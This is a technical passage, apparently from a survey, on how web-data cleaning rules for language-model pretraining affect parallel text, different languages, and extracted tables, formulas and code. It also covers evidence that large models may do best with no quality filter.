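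The experiment also covered only small models and languages in the Latin alphabet. Briakou and colleagues' results suggest that larger models would lose less. In *Just Go Parallel*, Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) provide related evidence for a different script. They added Chinese and Indonesian translations to mostly English training data for models of 1.1 billion parameters. Some models were trained with each sentence next to its translation, and another with the same sentences but the English half shuffled. With five examples in the prompt, the score from English to Chinese was 23.2 with adjacent pairs spread through training and 3.8 with shuffled ones. From English to Indonesian, the scores were 31.8 and 3.3.

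However, models can sometimes learn to translate without seeing texts and their translations side by side. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*, trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on English web pages and their machine translations into French. When they sampled the originals and translations separately, the model still reached 22.4 BLEU after 200 billion tokens. This may have worked because half of the training text was a translation of the other half, which is not true of any ordinary web crawl.

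Even then, pairing helped. After 120 billion tokens, a model trained only on separate pages scored 19.3, while a model trained on joined pairs for the first 100 billion tokens and separate pages for the last 20 billion scored 34.0. For English and Swahili, the first model scored 9.1 and the second 13.2.

Developers whose language filter removes translations can therefore add some back, but the timing matters. When Qorib and colleagues put all the translated pairs at the start of training, the model lost its ability to translate as training continued on other text. Putting them at the end raised the English-to-Indonesian score to 41.5. A model given only English-to-Indonesian pairs at the end scored 44.3 in that direction, but 0.1 from Indonesian to English.

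## Length limits and languages with short or long words

A length limit counts words, characters or lines and ignores their meaning, so it seems to favor no subject or language. Length limits often remove more pages than any other rule. Lucy and colleagues found that the English pages in their study failed MassiveText's page-length and repetition rules more often than its other rules. *Cabrita* (2023) reports that in a sample of Portuguese web text, 10.3% of pages had fewer than 50 words, 1.4% broke the limits on mean word length, and none exceeded 100,000 words. Only one rule removed more pages (16.3%). It required at least 200 different tokens, so short pages fail it too.

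### What the Olmo 3 figures count

Ettinger and colleagues report how many documents each cleaning step removed from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. The table lists the steps in order. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of documents reaching each step that failed it.

| Step | Documents removed | Share of starting pool | Share of those that reached the step |
|---|---|---|---|
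| Web addresses | 2.3 billion | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Length | 103.4 billion | 40.4% | 40.8% |
| Symbols | 56.5 billion | 22.1% | 37.7% |
| Repetition | 32.1 billion | 12.5% | 34.4% |
| Line edits | 7.1 billion | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| English filter | 6.2 billion | 2.4% | 11.4% |
| Suspect sentences | 9.3 billion | 3.7% | 19.4% |

(Ettinger and colleagues put the starting pool at 252.6 billion documents, but the removals and the 38.7 billion survivors add up to 255.6 billion, which also fits their percentages.)

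The Olmo 3 table counts documents, not tokens, and short documents contain little text. *Mangosteen* (Phatthiyaphaibun, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues, 2025) reports word counts for 200,000 Thai web pages. About 37% of the pages had 170 words or fewer, but by a rough calculation from those counts, they held only about 5% of the words. The 40% in the Olmo 3 table may likewise be a small part of the text, unless the pages removed for being too long held much of it.

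The length limits ran first, so a page that was both too short and full of symbols counts as removed for length. The symbol rules removed nearly as large a share of the pages that reached them as the length limits did.

The 40% also covers pages in every language, because Ettinger and colleagues left the slow English filter until late to save computing time. *FineWeb2* reports that about 40% of documents in a similar set of snapshots scored at least 0.65 for English, the threshold Olmo 3 uses. If the same share held for Olmo 3, its pool began with about 150 billion non-English documents, but the English filter removed only 6.2 billion, so earlier rules must have removed nearly all the others. One likely reason is a rule that requires two common English words, which *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* lists among the DCLM filters that Olmo 3 largely follows. The length limits may also have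 contributed, because a program that splits text at spaces can count a whole Chinese paragraph as a few words.

When the language filter runs earlier, the removals are counted under it instead. In *Essential-Web v1.0* it removed 50.8% of the documents that reached it. In one snapshot reported in *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small German model, the language filter left 0.83% of the pages. The document-level rules later removed 77% of the German pages that reached them, but this was only 0.5% of the original snapshot.

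### What each kind of limit catches

A minimum of 50 words per page removes short answers, captions, dictionary entries and haiku, however good they are. Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues raised the minimum to 200 for Thai because most shorter texts in their sample were of low quality or came from pornographic and gambling sites, though their published examples of short pages include an 80-word page with a plot summary of the film *Kingmaker*. A maximum of 100,000 words removes a web page containing all of *Moby-Dick*, although Rae and colleagues exempted their book collection. *SWEb* (2024), which describes a Scandinavian dataset, requires only 100 characters per page and relies on a trained extraction model to leave out most of the clutter.

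Limits on mean word length catch scanned books in which the software has split words into fragments or run them together. They can also catch lists of chemical names. In German, a shop's list of "Kühlschrank, Waschmaschine, Geschirrspüler" (refrigerator, washing machine, dishwasher) has a mean of 12.7 letters per word, above MassiveText's maximum of 10.

Line-length limits remove website menus, but also verse and dialogue. *KréyoLID From Language Identification Towards Language Mining* (2025) warns that they may exclude dictionaries. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a European Portuguese dataset that drops every line with fewer than 10 letters, so a recipe would lose "2 ovos" (2 eggs). *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* describes a gentler rule that removes short lines only in unbroken runs at the top or bottom of a page. Its developers admit that the rule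 would remove nothing from a page that begins and ends with a long line.

Some rules reject text whose tokens are too similar in length. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* lists one, probably meant for code, that drops files if the standard deviation of their token lengths is 3 or less. This rule would drop columns of numbers, and it would also drop much ordinary English if words count as tokens.

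### One sentence in three languages

The table applies MassiveText's limits on mean word length, a minimum of 3 characters and a maximum of 10, to an example sentence. The sentence is about a university library that lends books to all students for four weeks. The character counts exclude punctuation.

| Text | Letters or characters | Words | Mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The university library lends books to all students for four weeks. | 55 | 11 | 5.0 | Passes |
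| Die Universitätsbibliothek verleiht Bücher vier Wochen lang an alle Studierenden. | 71 | 10 | 7.1 | Passes |
| 大学图书馆允许所有学生借书四个星期。 | 17 | 1, if split at spaces | 17.0 | Too long |
| 大学 图书馆 允许 所有 学生 借 书 四 个 星期 | 17 | 10, if split into words | 1.7 | Too short |

Chinese text fails limits on mean word length whether or not it is first split into words. If it isn't split, a whole sentence counts as one very long word. Most Chinese words have only one or two characters, so even after splitting, a minimum mean of 3 characters per word would reject nearly any page of ordinary Chinese.

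Using the median word length instead, as Soldaini and colleagues did for Dolma, helps German because one long compound hardly changes the median. The English and German sentences both have a median of 5, but the Chinese sentence has a median of 2 and still fails.

Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues found that 63% of their Thai pages had a median word length of about 3, the minimum allowed. Raising the minimum to 4 would remove 70% of the pages.

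Length limits made for one language can fail in another even when both use the Latin alphabet. *The German Commons* (2025), which describes a collection of openly licensed German text, requires a mean word length between 4.8 and 7.3. The English soup recipe from earlier would be rejected because its mean is 4.1. The German library sentence meets this limit but exceeds another, on how much word lengths vary, because of its one 22-letter word. In a full page of text, one such word usually wouldn't break the limit.

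### mC4's line-length rule

C4's punctuation rule recognizes only the marks that end English sentences. Chinese has its own full stop, and Thai sentences often end with no mark. So for mC4, the multilingual dataset behind mT5, Google's researchers replaced the rule with one based on line length. According to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, a page must contain at least three lines of 200 or more characters.

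This rule works in any script, but 200 characters hold much more text in some languages than in others. At the rates in the library sentence, they hold about 33 English words, including spaces, and well over 100 Chinese words. A Chinese page therefore needs paragraphs with many more words to pass. The rule also rejects the soup recipe, and any book whose text file has a line break every 70 characters or so, because no line reaches 200 characters.

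Page counts by language give some indication of the effect. *mT5* (2020) lists them for mC4, and *FineWeb2* lists them for its own dataset, which does not require long lines.

| Language | Pages in mC4 | Pages in FineWeb2 |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 756 million | 699 million |
| Spanish | 416 million | 441 million |
| German | 397 million | 496 million |
| French | 333 million | 360 million |
| Vietnamese | 79 million | 61 million |
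| Japanese | 87 million | 400 million |

The two datasets are roughly the same size in the languages with alphabets, but FineWeb2 has almost five times as many Japanese pages. The line-length rule would produce this pattern, since Japanese also fits many words into few characters. But the datasets draw on different snapshots and use different language identifiers and deduplication methods, so other causes are possible. The counts also don't show how the missing pages affected mT5.

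### How FineWeb2 sets its thresholds

FineWeb2's developers adapted their limits to each language automatically. For a measure such as mean word length, they compared its distribution in English with its distribution in the new language, using either Wikipedia or unfiltered web pages as reference text. They tried five ways of setting the limit:

- **English** keeps the English limit unchanged.
- **MeanStd** puts the limit the same number of standard deviations from the mean as in English.
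- **Quantile** removes the same share of text as the English limit removes in English.
- **10Tail** removes exactly 10% of the reference text.
- **MedianRatio** multiplies the English limit by the ratio of the two languages' medians.

In symbols, if English has the limit t, mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the new language has mean μ′ and standard deviation σ′, MeanStd sets

t′ = μ′ + σ′ × (t − μ) / σ

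MedianRatio is the easiest to calculate by hand. If the average word lengths in the library sentence were typical medians, the limits of 3 and 10 would become 1.0 and 3.4 for Chinese, and 4.3 and 14.2 for German. All three sentences would then pass.

The developers tested these methods on Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. They trained 207 models, each with 1.46 billion parameters, on 29 billion tokens in a single language. For each group of rules, they ranked the methods by benchmark score in each language and averaged the ranks. The table shows the average ranks for the group that includes word length, from 1 (best) to 8 (worst).

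| Method | Limits from Wikipedia | Limits from web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile | 3.22 | 4.56 |
| MeanStd | 4.11 | Not trained |
| MedianRatio | 4.22 | 3.89 |
| 10Tail | 4.44 | 5.22 |

Using no filter ranked last, at 6.33. The developers chose Quantile with Wikipedia for this group. They trained no models with any method in which a single rule removed more than 75% of the data in at least one language, or removed nothing at all. This excluded the English limits, most likely because of the minimum word length in Chinese.

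The ranks do not show the effect of word length alone, because the developers also adjusted a rule on words without letters in the same group. They kept the limits of 50 and 100,000 words per page for every language and changed only the program that splits text into words. *FineWeb-zhtw* (2024) uses the same two numbers for Traditional Chinese. *DCAD-2000* (2025) describes a dataset that was cleaned by searching for unusual documents instead of applying fixed thresholds.

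FineWeb2 also gives detailed scores for six languages before and after applying all the filters together, using models trained on 350 billion tokens. The scores are rescaled so that guessing earns zero.

| Language | Overall, before | Overall, after | Reading comprehension, before | Reading comprehension, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 22.1 | 24.2 | 26.2 | 28.0 |
| Chinese | 20.9 | 22.5 | 25.7 | 26.9 |
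| French | 18.0 | 21.9 | 19.2 | 21.4 |
| Russian | 20.1 | 22.3 | 24.8 | 26.5 |
| Thai | 11.0 | 11.9 | 17.0 | 16.2 |
| Turkish | 19.3 | 20.7 | 17.8 | 15.5 |

Filtering improved the overall score in all six languages but lowered reading comprehension scores in Thai and Turkish. On THQuAD, a Turkish test in which the model writes its own answers, the score fell from 25.6 to 20.6. English models trained with C4's line rules also scored low on a similar test, CoQA, and the cause could again be a loss of short answers. But the THQuAD score rose to 26.1 when the developers repeated some of the surviving pages more often, without restoring any deleted text, so the model evidently did not need the deleted pages to do well on this test.

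### Testing length rules separately

Penedo and colleagues tested some length rules one at a time in English, including one that required a minimum average number of words per line and the short-line rule they adopted for FineWeb.

| Minimum average words per line | Tokens removed | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83% | 42.39 |
| 7 | 2.32% | 42.56 |
| 9 | 4.47% | 42.27 |

The score on ordinary benchmarks does not rise or fall steadily as the rule gets stricter, and the differences are small enough to be noise. Any effect of the rule was too small for the test to detect.

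Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues examined rules on page length and word length separately in Thai. They measured how well an existing Thai model predicted the pages that each rule kept, treating lower perplexity as a sign of better text, but did not retrain a model for either rule.

| Pages kept | Number of pages | Median perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 200,000 | 711 |
| 50 to 100,000 words | 182,976 | 707 |
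| 171 to 100,000 words | 126,596 | 693 |
| Median word length of 3 to 10 | 185,069 | 748 |

Raising the minimum page length from 50 to 171 words removed another 31% of the pages but lowered the median perplexity by only 2%, which is weak evidence for the paper's 200-word minimum. The word-length rule raised the median by 5%, although the paper's caption describes a reduction. The rule was kept even though it made the text slightly worse by the paper's own measure. Perplexity is a doubtful measure of quality, however, because repetitive spam can be easy to predict.

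Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues trained small models, of 124 million parameters, with and without their full set of quality rules. The rules raised the average score on SEA-HELM, a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, from 9.2 to 17.6. The researchers say that separate training runs would be the best way to choose the minimum length, but that they lacked the computing power.

A maximum page length might harm a model's ability to handle long documents. Ettinger and colleagues describe an ablation for the suspect-sentence rules in Olmo 3's web cleaning, but none for the length limits. Any harm would be hard to see in Olmo 3, because it learned to handle long documents mainly from PDFs, including 4.5 million with more than 32,000 tokens each. MassiveText's maximum of 100,000 words is also very high. At about 1.3 to 1.5 tokens per English word, a page of that length has at least 130,000 tokens,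 roughly twice as much text as Olmo 3 can read at once.

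## Formulas, tables and code lost in extraction and symbol filtering

Length limits and other cleaning rules apply only to the text that extraction produces. Extraction often loses formulas, tables and code, and rules about symbols and digits can then remove the pages where this material survived.

### How extractors decide what to keep

A web page is a tree of nested elements, each with a tag that marks it as, for example, a paragraph, a menu or a table cell. An extractor goes through the tree, picks out what looks like the main content and writes out its text. Tables, formulas and code, like menus and advertisements, tend to be short and to lack full sentences, so an extractor can mistake them for clutter.

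Common Crawl provides extracted text in WET files, which keep most of the page, including the menus. C4 and the first Dolma started from these files. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compares three open tools that are more selective. jusText splits a page into blocks and classifies each one by its length, its share of links and how many common words it has, such as "the", so it favors full sentences. trafilatura, which FineWeb and RefinedWeb use, has more elaborate rules, is designed to keep lists and tables, and can fall back on jusText. resiliparse, which DCLM uses, applies simple rules about tags and text patterns and is built for speed.

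### One page through four extractors

This invented page has a menu, a sentence, an equation, a table and a piece of Python code that prints the table:

```
Home | Physics | Contact
An object dropped from rest falls a distance d in t seconds.
d = ½gt²
t   d
1   5
2   20
3   45
for t in range(1, 4):
    d = 0.5 * 10 * t**2
    print(t, d)
```

The table shows what each approach would typically leave, assuming that the page stores its equation in MathML, a set of tags for mathematics.

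| Part of the page | WET file | resiliparse | trafilatura | jusText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | Kept | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Sentence | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Equation | d=12gt2 | d=12gt2 | Removed | Removed |
| Table | Numbers without the grid | Rows with spaces between cells | Grid in Markdown, a plain-text format | Removed |
| Code | Kept, perhaps without its layout | Kept with its layout | Run together on one line | Removed |

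The entries for tables and code under the three selective tools follow examples that Li, Gardner and colleagues published. Most of the others are inferences from how the tools work. Stripping the tags from the equation turns the fraction 1/2 into 12 and the raised 2 into an ordinary 2. Putting the code on one line stops it from running, because Python relies on line breaks and indentation.

Real pages give less consistent results. Resiliparse kept the rows of a table of moves on a Pokémon site but printed some numbers twice, while trafilatura kept the column headings but lost most of the contents.

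In *Nemotron-CC-Math*, Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues (2025) found equations stored as MathML, pictures and LaTeX, a typed notation in which the example would be `d = \frac{1}{2}gt^2`. Sites also change how they encode equations over time, so a fixed set of extraction rules soon misses some.

### What the symbol rules do next

MassiveText's rules require at least 80% of a page's words to contain a letter. If every string between spaces counts as a word, the resiliparse version of the example fails, because only 23 of its 35 words (66%) contain a letter. The trafilatura version does worse, at 47%, because the vertical bars in a Markdown table can count as words too. The jusText version has lost the most, with only the sentence left, and it is the only one that passes, at 100%.

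(All three versions are also shorter than the 50-word minimum. Adding 25 words of explanation to the resiliparse version would satisfy both rules.)

In general, each number on a page needs four ordinary words to balance it, so a long table fails unless it comes with a lot of prose. Other rules cause similar problems:

- MassiveText allows at most one hash sign per ten words, but every Python comment starts with one.
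- The example's mean word length is 3.0 characters, right at MassiveText's minimum, because numbers and variable names are short.
- C4's curly bracket rule would remove the page if its equation were in LaTeX.

The effect of a limit on digits depends on how much text is checked at once. Marin's *Dataset Card* describes rules for Wikipedia text that drop content if more than half of its characters are digits, or more than half are special characters. Digits make up 17% of the example page but 80% of its table, so a rule applied to each part separately would delete the table and keep the rest.

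The experiments below compare extractors or datasets and do not test the symbol rules separately. Any estimate of how much those rules harm a model's mathematics is therefore still an inference from how they work. The rules removed 22% of the documents in Olmo 3's starting pool, but that count does not separate useful tables from junk. Essential-Web avoids part of the problem by exempting pages that are likely to contain mathematics or code.

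The choice of extractor also affects which pages survive the later steps. Li, Gardner and colleagues ran the same crawl through all three tools, then applied DCLM's filters and deduplication to each result. Of the pages that survived in at least one version, only 39% survived in more than one. The symbol rules may explain part of the low overlap, but DCLM's quality classifier may too, and deduplication can keep a different copy of the same text each time.

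### Ordinary benchmarks show little difference

Penedo and colleagues found that pages re-extracted with trafilatura produced better models than WET text, with no cleaning except a basic language filter. They published the result only as a curve of average scores, with no separate test of mathematics, tables or code.

In *DataComp-LM* (2024), Li, Fang and colleagues compared three sources of text for DCLM. They cleaned each with RefinedWeb's rules and trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens. Both scores below are averages, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100.

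| Source of text | 22 core tests | All 53 tests |
|---|---|---|
| WET files | 20.7 | 12.2 |
| trafilatura | 24.5 | 12.5 |
| resiliparse | 24.1 | 13.4 |

They chose resiliparse because it scored about as well as trafilatura on the core tests and ran eight times as fast. Li, Gardner and colleagues later ran a similar comparison three times at the same model size. resiliparse averaged 28.3 and trafilatura 28.6, and runs with the same extractor differed by up to 1.9 points. A gap of 0.4 between the two tools is therefore noise, but the gap of more than 3 points between these tools and the WET files probably isn't.

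Since the tools keep different pages, developers can combine their output. Li, Gardner and colleagues merged the pages kept with each extractor, using slightly looser quality thresholds for trafilatura and jusText. This raised the supply from 386 billion tokens to 662 billion, and a 7-billion-parameter model scored 47.6 on the core tests instead of 47.4. A second round of deduplication removed 7% to 8% of the tokens in similar merged sets.

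The extra text helped more when data was scarce. In one test, training a small model required repeating the resiliparse text 15 times, and the model scored 30.8. With the merged text, training required fewer than 9 repeats and the model scored 33.5.

Newer extractors use small language models instead of fixed rules. *AICC* (2025) describes a dataset of 7.3 trillion tokens extracted with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. *Dripper* (2025) reports that training on text from a model-based extractor raised accuracy on general-knowledge tests from 45.6% to 47.5%. But Dripper's pipeline then applies MassiveText's rules, so even a perfectly extracted table can still be removed if too few of its words contain letters.

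### Tables and code

Li, Gardner and colleagues also tested the tools on pages with large data tables, which they chose before extraction so that no tool had an advantage. jusText kept 21 billion tokens of text from these pages, while trafilatura kept 59 billion and resiliparse 62 billion.

They then trained 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens each, mixing the table pages with ordinary web text. They tested the models on WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, scored from 0 to 100.

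| Extractor for the table pages | 10% table pages | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| resiliparse | 10.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| trafilatura | 2.2 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| jusText | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

A model trained on twice as many tokens with no added table pages scored 1.1. With jusText, scores barely improved even when half the training text came from table pages, because the tables were missing. Resiliparse's advantage cannot be due to more text about the subject, since the models in each column had the same share of table pages.

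The researchers presented each table in seven formats, and the resiliparse model did best in all of them, including Markdown, which trafilatura produces. The test format therefore doesn't explain the trafilatura model's low scores. The main reason may be that trafilatura often loses cell contents, but the researchers could not rule out differences in the surrounding text as a cause.

A model can learn to read tables late in training. When Li, Gardner and colleagues added table pages to the final stage of training for an existing DCLM model, its table score rose from 5.0 to 22.7. Its core score fell from 56.0 to 53.7, but averaging the new model's parameters with the original's reversed most of that drop and kept the table score at 22.4.

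For code, they chose tutorials, forum pages and documentation with blocks of code. They trained two sets of 7-billion-parameter models, one starting from a partly trained model and the other from scratch. A quarter of the training text was program files from another source, and in all but the last row another quarter was code pages. The table shows the percentage of short programming problems the models solved at the first attempt.

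| Extractor for the code pages | Partly trained, five languages | Partly trained, Python | From scratch, five languages | From scratch, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| resiliparse | 25.0 | 26.7 | 18.1 | 20.5 |
| trafilatura | 24.0 | 28.0 | 18.6 | 23.2 |
| jusText | 21.4 | 25.0 | 16.1 | 19.4 |
| No code pages | 22.5 | 28.1 | 18.9 | 21.9 |

jusText did worst in both settings, worse than leaving the pages out. The researchers suggest that resiliparse did slightly better than trafilatura in the first setting because it preserves line breaks and indentation. The Python scores do not support this. Python depends on indentation more than the other languages do, yet trafilatura, which destroys it, scored higher both times. The program files may have taught the models correct layout anyway. There was only one run per row, so differences of a point or two could also be noise.

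### More mathematics or better-preserved mathematics?

Training on mathematical web pages usually makes a model better at mathematics, even if the pages have lost some of their formulas. Measuring the value of the formulas therefore requires comparing models trained on the same amount of mathematical text, ideally from the same pages, with and without the missing formulas.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) come closest to this in *MegaMath*. They converted MathML and other mathematical elements into LaTeX before extraction so that the extractor would keep them as text. They then further trained an existing 1-billion-parameter model on 15 billion tokens of mathematical pages from one 2024 crawl.

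| Further training | Five main mathematics tests | Five other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| trafilatura, formulas not converted | 22.0 | 19.2 |
| resiliparse, formulas converted | 22.5 | 18.6 |
| trafilatura, formulas converted | 23.8 | 20.6 |

Training on mathematical pages without converting their formulas raised the main score by 10.8 points. Converting the formulas added another 1.8, about a seventh of the total gain. The rest came from the words, numbers and surviving formulas on the pages, and perhaps partly from the additional training itself, which the original model did not have.

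The 1.8-point difference probably understates the value of formulas, because equations already typed in LaTeX could survive in both versions, but it is also small for one run of a small model. The choice of extractor mattered almost as much, with trafilatura beating resiliparse by 1.3 points when formulas were converted. Zhou and colleagues attribute this gap to resiliparse keeping more clutter.

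Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report larger gains from reconstructing pages more thoroughly. They took web addresses from earlier mathematics datasets, fetched the pages and displayed them in lynx, a text-only browser that preserves the layout of equations and code. A language model, Phi-4, then removed the clutter and rewrote the formulas in LaTeX. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) lists the resulting dataset among the training data for NVIDIA's models.

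For example, the new version of one blog post about multiplying matrices includes the author's code with its indentation. Two earlier datasets, OpenWebMath and FineMath, include the text introducing a "brute force solution" but omit the solution itself. In MegaMath's most heavily refined subset, a language model has rewritten the post, dropped the code and added a multiple-choice question.

To compare the datasets, the researchers continued training an 8-billion-parameter model for 300 billion tokens, taking 30% of the text in each run from one mathematics dataset. The second column shows roughly how many times each dataset had to repeat to supply its 90 billion tokens. MATH is a set of competition problems, GSM8K is a set of school word problems, and HumanEval is a coding test.

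| Mathematics dataset | Passes through the data | MATH | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebMath | 6.1 | 34.2 | 76.4 | 38.3 |
| MegaMath-Web | Less than 1 | 31.6 | 78.2 | 36.3 |
| FineMath-3+ | 2.6 | 34.6 | 79.5 | 37.8 |
| Nemotron-CC-Math-3+ | Less than 1 | 44.2 | 80.1 | 40.3 |

The share was fixed at 30%, so the amount of mathematical text cannot explain the difference in scores. Repetition does not fully explain it either, since MegaMath-Web did not repeat and scored lowest on MATH. But the datasets also contain different pages, and only the new one was cleaned with Phi-4. When the researchers cleaned a sample of pages with four different language models, the MATH score ranged from 36.6 to 40.6 depending on the model. The gain of nearly 10 points over FineMath therefore cannot be credited to the recovered symbols alone.

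The headline figure overstates the coding gains. The paper reports a 14.3-point improvement over FineMath on MBPP+, a stricter version of the MBPP coding test, but FineMath's score there was oddly low, at 29.2. On MBPP itself, FineMath was ahead, 57.6 to 56.2.

### Marin's tests of text format

Marin, an open project that publishes its training experiments, including those that fail, converted Wikipedia, scientific papers from arXiv and the question site Stack Exchange into Markdown, preserving tables, LaTeX and code blocks. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* gives the same conclusion for all three: "No major improvement compared to control." Mixing several formats of Wikipedia and arXiv text also made no major difference.

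According to Marin's account of its 8-billion-parameter model, the developers ran these tests by briefly continuing to train a mostly trained model, with some of the usual text replaced by the source under test. The control used only the usual text. The tests therefore measured whether adding Markdown Wikipedia helped, but didn't compare it with a plain version. Replacing so much web text also tended to lower task scores, whatever the source, until the developers added a set of worked tasks called FLAN. A small benefit from better formatting would have been hard to see.

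A separate Marin comparison of extraction methods found that preserving some formatting lowered the loss on Paloma, the collection of test texts that Weber and colleagues also used. But loss is sensitive to trivial details of format. During training, Marin's loss rose on tweets and Reddit posts, and the developers traced this to a space at the end of the test texts that was missing from the training texts. The lower loss from preserving formatting may likewise mean only that the training text looks more like the test text. The developers still used all three Markdown datasets in the final stage of training, partly because an earlier version of the model had been worse at Markdown than Llama 8B.

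## Training with no filter at all

A developer who worries about what cleaning rules remove could train without them. Early evidence was against this, since T5 did worse on every task when Raffel and colleagues trained it on unfiltered text. But Gao's *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) found that filtering too aggressively could also lower a model's scores on many tasks. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), by Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, found that a large enough model, trained for long enough, does best with no filter at all.

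This result applies when developers have plenty of computing power but too little good text, so the model must train on the same pages many times.

### One pool and five filters

Mohri and colleagues took a sample of 670 million tokens from DCLM-Pool, a huge collection of uncleaned text from Common Crawl, and made five filtered versions of it. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the share each filter kept, show how much text was left and how many times a training run of 6.7 billion tokens would repeat it.

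| Training text | Share kept | Tokens left | Passes in 6.7 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered pool | 100% | 670 million | 10 |
| Stop-word rule (requires common English words) | 50.4% | 338 million | 20 |
| Repetition rules | 45.3% | 304 million | 22 |
| English filter | 28.2% | 189 million | 35 |
| RefinedWeb's rules | 13% | 87 million | 77 |
| DCLM-Baseline (rules and a quality classifier) | 2.1% | 14 million | 476 |

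They trained models of five sizes, from 15 million to 7 billion parameters, for many different durations. For each run they tuned weight decay, which helps limit memorization. Their main measure was the loss on held-out text.

The small models did better when trained on text filtered with rules. Models with about 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered pool, given enough training. The pool includes all the pages that the filters kept, so the choice is between repeating those pages more often and mixing them with everything else.

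DCLM-Baseline was at a particular disadvantage because its filter left so little data. Mohri and colleagues therefore tried a larger version with 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb's rules had kept. Training on the unfiltered pool still worked better with a large enough model and enough training.

Loss can also be a biased measure here, because a model trained on raw web text has an advantage if the test text is raw too. The researchers therefore tested the models on three sets of easy multiple-choice questions, about everyday objects, science and social situations. The scores were much noisier than the losses but showed roughly the same pattern.

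### Why size and training length both matter

In a short training run, every junk page takes the place of a useful one, so filtering helps. This advantage fades as the filtered pages repeat and the model starts to memorize them. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model on 75 million tokens of filtered web text. Its loss on new text was lowest after 16 passes and rose for the rest of the 100-pass run. With a larger, unfiltered dataset, the loss takes longer to start rising.

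Training longer on unfiltered data is not enough for a small model, which may lack the capacity to learn both useful text and junk. A large model can learn both, and it also memorizes a small filtered dataset sooner than a small model does.

To measure how much training the pool needs, Mohri and colleagues defined a crossing point. For a model with M parameters and a pool of m tokens, it is

N*(M, m) = the smallest N for which loss(pool, N) < the lowest loss(filtered text, N′) for any N′

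Here N and N′ are lengths of training. The comparison uses the best training length for the filtered text, so the pool cannot come out ahead just because the other model trained for too long. The table shows roughly where training on the pool overtook training on text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules, for a 1-billion-parameter model.

| Pool | Passes needed | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | 1 | 0.7 billion |
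| 2 billion tokens | 3 | 6 billion |
| 10 billion tokens | 10 | 100 billion |

A pool 15 times as large needed about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer passes over the data. An 80-million-parameter model eventually crossed over when trained on the smallest pool, but showed no sign of doing so on the largest.

This qualifies much of the evidence for cleaning rules, which comes from short runs of small models, including the FineWeb tests. Those runs measure how much a rule helps when good text is plentiful, but not whether it would still help a large model that has to train on the remaining pages dozens of times.

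### Adding junk on purpose

Mohri and colleagues also added worthless or nearly worthless text, using random strings in one set of tests and documents with their words shuffled in another. This did no lasting harm to the average loss of large models trained for long enough. At 330 million parameters, adding twice as much shuffled text as original text even lowered the loss on ordinary web pages.

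One possible reason is that shuffled documents still contain some information. A shuffled recipe shows that "onion" and "simmer" tend to occur together, though it contains no information about grammar. The extra text may also slow memorization.

Chen and colleagues provide some support for the second explanation. When they replaced 15% of the input tokens with random ones, their model reached a lowest loss of 3.841 after 28 passes through the data, compared with 4.015 after 16 passes without the replacement. But their model always had to predict the original token, whereas a model trained on random strings has to predict the random text itself.

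The kind of added text may matter too. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026), mixing in fresh web pages reduced the harm from repeating scientific papers, but not the harm from repeating program code.

Junk is more harmful when it replaces good text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) kept the amount of training text fixed and shuffled the words in a varying share of the documents. Models trained on cleaner mixtures generally did better, even on test text that was more heavily shuffled than their training text. The main exception was a model trained without any shuffled documents.

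The benefit of the shuffled text shrank when Mohri and colleagues measured loss only on the beginning of each document, and it disappeared on the first token. At that point the model has no earlier words to show whether the document is shuffled, so it has to allow for both possibilities. The researchers don't expect larger models to overcome this disadvantage.

The increase in loss has an upper limit. Suppose two thirds of the training documents are shuffled, and a word begins an ordinary document with probability p. Before seeing any of a document, the model's best prediction still gives that word a probability of at least p/3, so its loss on the first token rises by at most log 3, or about 1.1. Over a document of 1,000 tokens, this adds about 0.001 to the average loss. Mohri and colleagues consider the effect unimportant because most uses of a model involve more than a few tokens.

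### A small mathematical model

Mohri and colleagues use a much simpler system than a language model to illustrate one possible reason why junk would harm only small models. The system multiplies each input by a matrix, or grid of numbers, to produce a prediction. The matrix has a limited rank, which is the number of independent patterns it can hold.

Each kind of text is a separate task that requires one pattern. The inputs for different tasks have nothing in common, so the system can always tell them apart. With k patterns to learn and room for only r of them, the lowest possible average error is

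error = σ²ᵣ₊₁ + … + σ²ₖ + noise

The σ² values, ordered from largest to smallest, measure how much each pattern adds to the error if the system does not learn it. A common pattern has a larger value than a rare one of the same strength.

Suppose useful pages make up 13% of the text and junk makes up 87%, and each has one pattern to learn. The two patterns are equally strong and unrelated. Leaving noise aside, a rank-1 system, which can learn only one pattern, does best on average by learning the junk. Its average error is 0.13, but its error on useful pages is 1, the same as if it had learned nothing.

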